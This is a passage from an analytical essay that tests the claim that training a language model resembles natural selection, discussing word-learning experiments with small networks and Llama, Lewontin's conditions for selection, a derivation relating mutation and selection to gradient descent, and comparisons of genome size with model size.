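Children also learn words from sentences, without seeing what the words refer to. Someone who hears "Susie learned to dax last winter" and "People dax on tall mountains where there's lots of snow" can guess that daxing is something like skiing. *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a small network could learn to do this from about as much language as a child hears in a year.

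They used meta-learning to train networks to learn from a prompt without further changes to their weights. Each exercise had five sentences containing the same fairly rare word, which the researchers replaced with the same placeholder in every exercise. The networks were trained to predict the sentences one token at a time. To predict the later sentences well, a network had to use what the earlier ones revealed about the missing word. One set of networks practiced on 7,790 words from a 5.8-million-token collection of speech to children, and another on 15,821 words from BabyLM text. Both sets also trained on ordinary sentences.

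For the test, the researchers took four words that the networks had never practiced, with four example sentences each. They then presented a new sentence with a gap and checked which word's examples made it most probable. Guessing would be right 25% of the time:

| | Speech to children | BabyLM text |
|---|---|---|
| Small networks with practice | 72% | 77% |
| Llama-3 8B | 71% | 78% |
| Llama-3 8B with practice | 79% | 87% |

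The small networks did about as well as Llama, which had trained on vastly more text. The comparison isn't entirely fair to either. Llama's pretraining data probably included the real words, and perhaps the very sentences. But Llama received "dax" instead of a neutral placeholder, and the spelling of a made-up word can mislead a model.

A network could also score well by matching topics. A new sentence about snow goes with other sentences about snow, whatever the missing word means. Wang and colleagues therefore gave Llama another test with unrelated sentences, where only the part of speech could help. After "A dax needs two people", for example, "dax" should fit where a noun belongs. Llama was right 64% of the time without practice and 83% with it, compared with 50% for guessing. It also wrote reasonable definitions after practice. Given one sentence in which a collector inspects a pocket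 watch and disappoints the seller by calling it a "swiz", it defined the word as something that isn't genuine. The dictionary meaning is a deception or trick.

Llama improved even though the researchers froze all of its weights except those representing the placeholder and the mark between sentences. So few weights can hardly contain a new ability to learn words. Most of the ability must have been in Llama already, as a by-product of ordinary pretraining, and practice gave it a better signal for when to use it. This is closer to what Wright claims than the small networks' success, which depended on exercises that researchers designed. But Llama was learning a new word in a language it already knew very well, and every clue about "swiz" came from the English words around it.

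### Learned biases or imitated ones

Large models might seem to have these biases only because they have read about them. The experiments with daxes and feps are famous, so a model asked to find the dax could be repeating the textbook answer. But a model that was repeating textbooks would probably show a strong mutual-exclusivity bias, as the children they describe do, and the models that Thai and colleagues tested had a weak one. Networks trained only on speech and pictures are better evidence because they never saw any text. Wang and colleagues' small networks are also better evidence because they were tested on words that the researchers had kept out of their training.

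Imitation in a looser sense is harder to rule out. English speakers mostly name objects by shape, so a network trained on pictures and captions will learn that shape predicts names. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* illustrates how completely such a bias can depend on the data. A network that practices on categories defined by shape should acquire a shape bias, and one that practices on categories defined by color should acquire a color bias. A bias acquired this way is real, because the network applies it to objects nobody has named before. But its content comes from people's naming habits, so the network has recovered it from human data rather than reinvented it independently.

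The toddlers in Smith and colleagues' study also learned their shape bias from names that adults had chosen. If children normally acquire it that way, a network's learning of the same bias corresponds to a child's learning to talk rather than to natural selection. To support Wright's view, the network would have to acquire whatever enabled the toddlers to learn from those toys. Llama's ability to work out "swiz" is a better candidate for that than any preference for shape, though a five-year-old's skill with new words also depends on years of learning earlier ones.

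## Whether training resembles natural selection

Wright's fourth premise is that a language model takes shape by a kind of natural selection. He thinks nobody should be surprised when networks develop mechanisms that do what mechanisms in the brain do, because at some level the same process of engineering produced both. He also says that computers work out how to generate language "by trial and error", which is a fair description of natural selection but a poor one of gradient descent. In the step that made "charity" more probable, the software calculated which way to move each weight and didn't try any alternatives.

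### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual test for natural selection comes from the biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*. Slightly simplified, it has three conditions:

- Variation: the individuals in a population differ from one another.
- Inheritance: offspring resemble their parents.
- Differential reproduction: some kinds of individual leave more offspring than others.

Lewontin's 1970 version required offspring to inherit their parents' reproductive success. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that this is too strict. If tall people have more children and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height then stops affecting how many children people have. Lewontin's later versions require only that offspring resemble their parents. In one of them, quoted in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, he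 calls all three conditions necessary, so a process that fails any of them isn't natural selection.

The conditions don't require genes, or even life. Lewontin describes experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues in which an enzyme copied RNA molecules in a test tube, with occasional errors. When the mixture contained a substance that interferes with copying, the original molecules took 4.1 minutes to double in number, while a resistant variant took 2.0 minutes. After 41 minutes at those rates, the original would have doubled 10 times and the variant 20.5 times, so the ratio of variant to original molecules would have grown by a factor of 2¹⁰·⁵, or about 1,450. If molecules in a test tube can undergo natural selection, we can't rule it out for networks just because they aren't alive.

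Godfrey-Smith also answers two other easy objections to Wright. Variation doesn't have to be random, although selection explains less of the result if the variation is biased toward useful changes. And biologists don't need to distinguish natural from artificial selection in their theory, so it doesn't matter that engineers chose what the network should get better at.

### A training run has no population

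Gradient descent does not easily meet the first condition for natural selection, a population, because a training run normally involves one network. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro treat all the values its weights could have as the population. In their account, the random starting weights supply the initial variation, and each training step is a small mutation. But a network has only one set of weights at a time, and the other possible sets can't compete with it because they don't exist.

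A network is almost identical before and after a training step, but it has not reproduced, so the similarity only looks like inheritance. A person resembles herself the day before in the same way. According to Godfrey-Smith, natural selection needs offspring that are more similar to their parents than to individuals picked at random from the parents' generation. When only one network is trained, there are no other networks to use for this comparison.

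Training also doesn't involve differential reproduction. A network that predicts badly stays in training and usually gets a larger correction. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro write that a model "survives" if it can predict text and otherwise dies, but they acknowledge that survival and death are metaphors. Even real deaths wouldn't be enough for natural selection. Godfrey-Smith considers a population in which disease kills more of one type than of another before anyone reproduces, and he largely agrees with those who count this as only part of natural selection.

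The analogy also fits poorly with van Oostendorp and D’Alessandro's own definition of evolution, which they give when distinguishing it from learning: "blind variation and environmental selection operating over populations across generations". The changes in gradient descent aren't blind, and there are no populations or generations.

Features inside a network don't copy themselves, which weakens the case for treating them as a population under selection, even though those that help prediction grow stronger and others fade. Biologists do apply selection to the parts of a body, but in an example Lewontin discusses, the parts copy themselves. In this theory of immunity, the body has many types of cell, each producing a different antibody, and an infection makes the matching type multiply.

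Selection in the full sense is easier to find among models than within one. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Wright also described a "second level of evolution", in which consumers and businesses choose some models over others. Many models are on the market at once, and companies tend to reuse what worked in a successful model when they build the next ones. This comes much closer to meeting Lewontin's conditions than training does. But it happens to whole products over several years, so it can't explain how a single training run produces a map of word meanings.

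### Random mutations and gradient descent

Wright's premise has a better defense in the mathematics. Buckman says in a note to *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that, given a handful of assumptions, evolution becomes gradient descent, because the expected change in any trait follows the slope of fitness. He doesn't derive this, but a simple case is easy to work out.

Suppose that all parents have the same value w of some trait, and that each of their offspring has w + ε, where ε is a small random mutation. Mutations are equally likely to go up or down, so their average is zero. Call the average of their squares σ². An individual with the value w + ε goes on to leave F(w + ε) offspring of its own, and for small mutations

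F(w + ε) ≈ F(w) + ε × F′(w),

where F′ is the slope of F. To get the average trait in the next generation, before any new mutations, we weight each individual by how many offspring it leaves:

average change = average of [ε × F(w + ε)] ÷ average of F(w + ε).

The average of ε is zero and the average of ε² is σ², so this becomes

average change ≈ σ² × F′(w) ÷ F(w) = σ² × slope of ln F.

For example, suppose the parents' legs are 10 centimeters long, and half their offspring have 9-centimeter legs and half have 11-centimeter legs. Those with short legs leave 4 offspring each, and those with long legs leave 6. The average leg length in the next generation is (9 × 4 + 11 × 6) ÷ 10 = 10.2 centimeters. The formula gives the same increase of 0.2, since σ² is 1, the slope is 1 and F(10) is 5.

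Now let w be a weight in a network, and let the number of copies a network leaves be proportional to the probability it gives to "charity". The training error is L = −ln p(charity), so ln F is the same as −L apart from a constant. The average change is therefore

−σ² × ∂L/∂w,

which is the formula for gradient descent, with σ² in place of the step size η. The same holds for every weight in a large network if the mutations to different weights are independent and equally large. A real population of networks that mutated and reproduced in this way would, on average, take the same step that the software calculates for a single network.

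The equivalence holds only on average and only for small mutations. A finite population also drifts by chance and can keep several variants at once, whereas gradient descent updates a single network. A large mutation can jump across a dip in fitness that small steps would never cross. In nature, the fitness slope also keeps changing as predators, parasites and rivals evolve, while the training data stay the same.

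The equivalence also leaves out how much work it takes to find the slope. With a billion weights, a random mutation is almost at right angles to the best direction, with a typical cosine of about 1/√1,000,000,000, or 0.00003. A population would have to average over an enormous number of mutants to find a direction that software can calculate from one network. Buckman mentions this difference in efficiency, which helps explain how training could take only months. But calculating the direction from one network removes the variation and reproduction that made the process natural selection.

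A more basic problem is that following a slope doesn't distinguish evolution from learning. If a child's brain corrects itself a little after each mistake, it may also move along a slope toward fewer mistakes, and we would still say that the child is learning. van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro face this problem too. They use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's ladder of abilities. At the bottom are Darwinian creatures, whose behavior changes only from one generation to the next. One step up are Skinnerian creatures, which learn from rewards during their own lives. They call this kind of learning "evolution in miniature" because it also generates variations and keeps what works. They distinguish the two by whether the change happens across generations or within one individual's life, and a network changes its weights within a single training run.

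Evolution and training both depend on history, because each builds on whatever is already there. Naomi Saphra, who compares finished networks to organisms, gave an example to Quanta Magazine (2025). An easy early phase of training seriously harms larger networks, which get locked into simple solutions, though starting with orderly text such as *The Wall Street Journal* had seemed sensible when she was a student training networks on messy social media text. An animal's ancestry similarly limits what it can evolve into, but a person's early habits also limit what she learns later, and neither comparison requires a population of networks.

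### Which part of a network's history is evolution?

People who compare networks with living things don't agree on what corresponds to what:

| | Design of the network | Pretraining | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright | People's contribution | Evolution and childhood learning | Not part of the comparison |
| van Oostendorp and D’Alessandro | Genome | Evolution | Not part of the comparison |
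| Buckman | Not part of the comparison | Evolution | Learning during life |
| Evolution as design | Evolution | Learning during life | Short-term memory |

van Oostendorp and D’Alessandro want to settle the dispute over nativism. They distinguish learning from maturation, in which an innate language faculty unfolds as a child hears speech, much as a body grows when it gets food. If pretraining is neither of these but evolution, then a fluent language model is no evidence about whether children learn their language or mature into it. They also make a testable prediction, which is essentially that a trained model will pass the two-part test of readiness described earlier.

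Their account has an internal difficulty. They call the transformer's design a "digital genome" that limits what the network can become, and compare this to the way universal grammar limits which languages a child can acquire. But if the design is the genome, training happens after the genome is fixed, as a child's learning does. Evolution would then correspond to the engineers' work on the design.

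They also take the comparison of time scales too far. They cite a ChatGPT estimate that a person would need 2,855 years to read GPT-3's training text, and they say that a model goes through more "generations" of selection than there have been in the history of life. OLMo-7B, the model whose word meanings researchers followed through training, took 557,000 steps. If each step counts as a generation, a bacterium that divides every hour goes through the same number in 64 years. Nothing about a training step makes it equivalent to a human generation, even though 557,000 human generations of 25 years each would take about 14 million years, which sounds like Wright's "millions and millions".

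Buckman makes a different comparison, matching training with evolution and in-context learning with what people do during their lives. Neural networks have separate phases of training and use, they need far more text than a person ever reads, and training them on a new skill can ruin an old one. People don't learn like that, but he thinks evolution has all of these features. He considers in-context learning closer to human learning because it is quick and needs only a few examples.

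He concedes that the match isn't perfect, because a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a newborn and already speaks English, for instance. This is a bigger problem than he suggests, since pretraining has then done much of what childhood does for a person. Wright's version, in which pretraining covers both evolution and childhood, handles this better. In-context learning also doesn't last from one prompt to the next, which is why *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* compares the language models of 2024 with people who have a form of amnesia.

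### When networks rely on their weights

*Predictability Shapes Adaptation* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) tested a division between weights and context close to Buckman's. In biology, a trait that is useful in every generation can become fixed in the genes. When conditions vary but there are reliable signs of what is coming, flexibility is an advantage. Water fleas, for example, grow protective spines only after detecting chemicals from predators. The paper examined whether a transformer similarly stores stable facts in its weights and uses its prompt for changeable ones.

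In one task, a small transformer received pictures of handwritten characters, each of which had the label 0 or 1. Every prompt contained two labeled characters and then a third picture, which showed one of those two characters again. The network could get its label by copying from the prompt, or by having memorized the labels of all 1,623 characters. The researchers varied two things:

- Stability was the chance that a character's label stayed the same from one training step to the next.
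- Reliability was the chance that a label in the prompt was correct.

To find out which source a network relied on, they gave it prompts with a freshly drawn set of labels, which could conflict with those from training. They then measured its error twice, once against the labels in the prompt and once against the current labels in training:

reliance on context = error against training labels ÷ (error against prompt labels + error against training labels).

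If the errors are 0.9 against the training labels and 0.1 against the prompt labels, the score is 0.9, so the network mostly follows the prompt. In a second task, the network was given ten points on a wave and had to continue it. The researchers varied how fast the wave changed during training and how much noise they added to the points. Altogether they trained 819 networks.

The results mostly fit the biological principle. With the waves, networks relied less on context as conditions became more stable, and in a completely stable environment they relied on their weights however clear the prompt was. With the characters, the networks' use of context depended mostly on how reliable the prompts were until the labels were almost permanent, and then it fell sharply. However, networks with perfectly reliable prompts could keep using them even when the labels never changed. Biologists would expect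 an organism to lose such flexibility, because maintaining it takes resources.

Networks also switched strategy during training. When the characters' labels never changed, the networks typically copied from the prompt at first and later came to rely on their weights. Ku and colleagues compare this with Conrad Waddington's classic experiment on fruit flies. Heat made some flies develop wings without a certain vein, and after generations of selection such wings appeared without heat. But the networks that learned waves could switch from weights to context. The researchers suspected that a network starts with whichever strategy is easier to learn. To test this, they cut the number of characters to 100, which made memorizing much easier, and the networks now started with their weights and moved toward context. In a later version of the paper, Ku and colleagues therefore explain the switches by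 which strategy is best in the long run and how hard it is to acquire.

The networks were small and the tasks artificial, and the researchers claim a similarity only in function, not in mechanism. Any sensible system that can adapt both slowly and quickly should behave this way. People, for example, memorize their own address and look up a hotel's, but we don't conclude from this that memorizing is a form of natural selection.

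The finding is more useful for explaining why pretraining might not produce a newborn's ability to learn language. Languages change within centuries, and a child may grow up among speakers of a different language from her ancestors'. Genes change too slowly to encode each new vocabulary, so natural selection would favor an ability to learn whatever language is around. But a language model keeps encountering the same languages during training, so if the finding extends to language, gradient descent would favor such an ability much less.

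### Evolution as a designer of learners

One can also compare evolution with the work engineers do before training, when they decide how many layers a network has, how its units connect, how its weights change and what counts as success. On this view, evolution set the corresponding features of the brain, including its overall wiring and what it finds rewarding. The cortex, where much of a person's knowledge resides, then learns more or less from scratch. Other parts, such as the brainstem, learn little and contain ready-made reflexes like vomiting. Pretraining would correspond to a person's life, and a network with random weights would correspond to a newborn's cortex.

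The design of an image-processing network strongly affects what it learns, even without pretraining. In a convolutional network, each unit receives a small patch of the picture and the same weights apply to every patch, while in a fully connected network, each unit receives the whole picture. Trained on the same photographs, the two learn very different things, although both start from random weights. Conversely, two networks with the same design and similar data often end up alike. People everywhere might therefore develop similar language abilities because their brains have the same layout and learn from similar experiences, even if their brains contain nothing about language at birth.

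If this is right, Wright has compared training to the wrong thing, and engineers did the part of the job that evolution did for people. The reply is that wiring can restrict what a brain learns so strongly that it does the same job as pretraining. It may not matter much for predicting a child's behavior whether her preference for some grammars comes from the layout of her brain or from the strength of particular connections. But it matters for Wright's comparison, because gradient descent changes only the strength of a transformer's connections and leaves its layout the same.

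### How much fits in a genome

The size of the human genome is a reason to doubt that evolution set the brain's connections one by one. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each can be one of four kinds, which takes two bits to specify:

3,000,000,000 × 2 bits = 6,000,000,000 bits = 750 megabytes.

The language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. At the usual 16 bits each, they take up 810 gigabytes, 1,080 times as much as the human genome. If only 2 of every 16 bits carried information, the weights would still hold 135 times as much as the genome. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, about 17,000 for every bit in the genome, and the genome also encodes the rest of the body. Most of what determines a connection's strength must therefore come from growth and experience. Buckman lists the size of the genome among the weak points of his analogy.

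The genomic bottleneck could also lead evolution and training to different kinds of solution. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* argues that natural selection favors simple solutions much more strongly than gradient descent does, because everything must fit into the genome and each generation can add only a handful of bits. In its example of honesty, looking like a good friend was useful to our ancestors, and genes for actually being one were simpler than genes containing a complete guide to lying. Gradient descent adjusts every weight for every batch of text, so the network can store huge numbers of separate patterns. For language, this would mean that evolution could provide only a few general biases, while a network can store many particular facts about English along with any general rules.

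But a small genome can still contain strong biases. A short instruction such as "connect every cell to its neighbors" can determine billions of connections. McCoy and Griffiths's program for generating practice languages is 21 kilobytes, about 0.003% of the size of the genome, yet practice on those languages gave a network a strong bias toward similar ones. Some whole language models are fairly small too. SmolLM2-360M, the model that predicted brain activity during reading, takes up about 720 megabytes at 16 bits per weight.

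Wright's first premise, that children inherit equipment for language, is compatible with the size of the genome, but that size is evidence against their inheriting it in the form that pretraining produces. The genome's 750 megabytes have to hold compact instructions for building a brain that then learns, whereas a language model's weights aren't generated from instructions that small.

### Whether the argument needs natural selection

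By Lewontin's conditions, training a single network isn't natural selection. Wright can say that training resembles natural selection because both make small improvements that add up to structures nobody designed. But learning can do that too, so the resemblance gives him no reason to say that training is "at least as much" evolution as learning.

This damages his conclusion less than one might expect. A dialysis machine filters blood as kidneys do, although it did not evolve. His first three premises are that children inherit equipment for language, that a network starts without it, and that a trained network has a counterpart to it. If they are true, they are enough to show that training gave the network what evolution gave children.

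Wright's explanation of why networks should come to resemble brains depends on the fourth premise, but it is weak even with that premise. Natural selection also produced species without language, such as deer. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* argues that even a second run of evolution, starting from something like a jellyfish, would almost certainly produce different results. So a network could evolve in the strictest sense and still have nothing like the human equipment for learning language. The prediction task, and the fact that the text comes from people who already have that equipment, better explain any resemblance.

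The fourth premise also can't establish what Wright most needs to show, that training produced something like a child's inheritance as well as something like what she learns. The same adjustments to the same weights produce both, so we can't tell which of the two a given structure belongs to by calling the process evolution. That depends on the third premise, and on whether the network's counterpart to the child's inheritance helps it learn a language it has never encountered.
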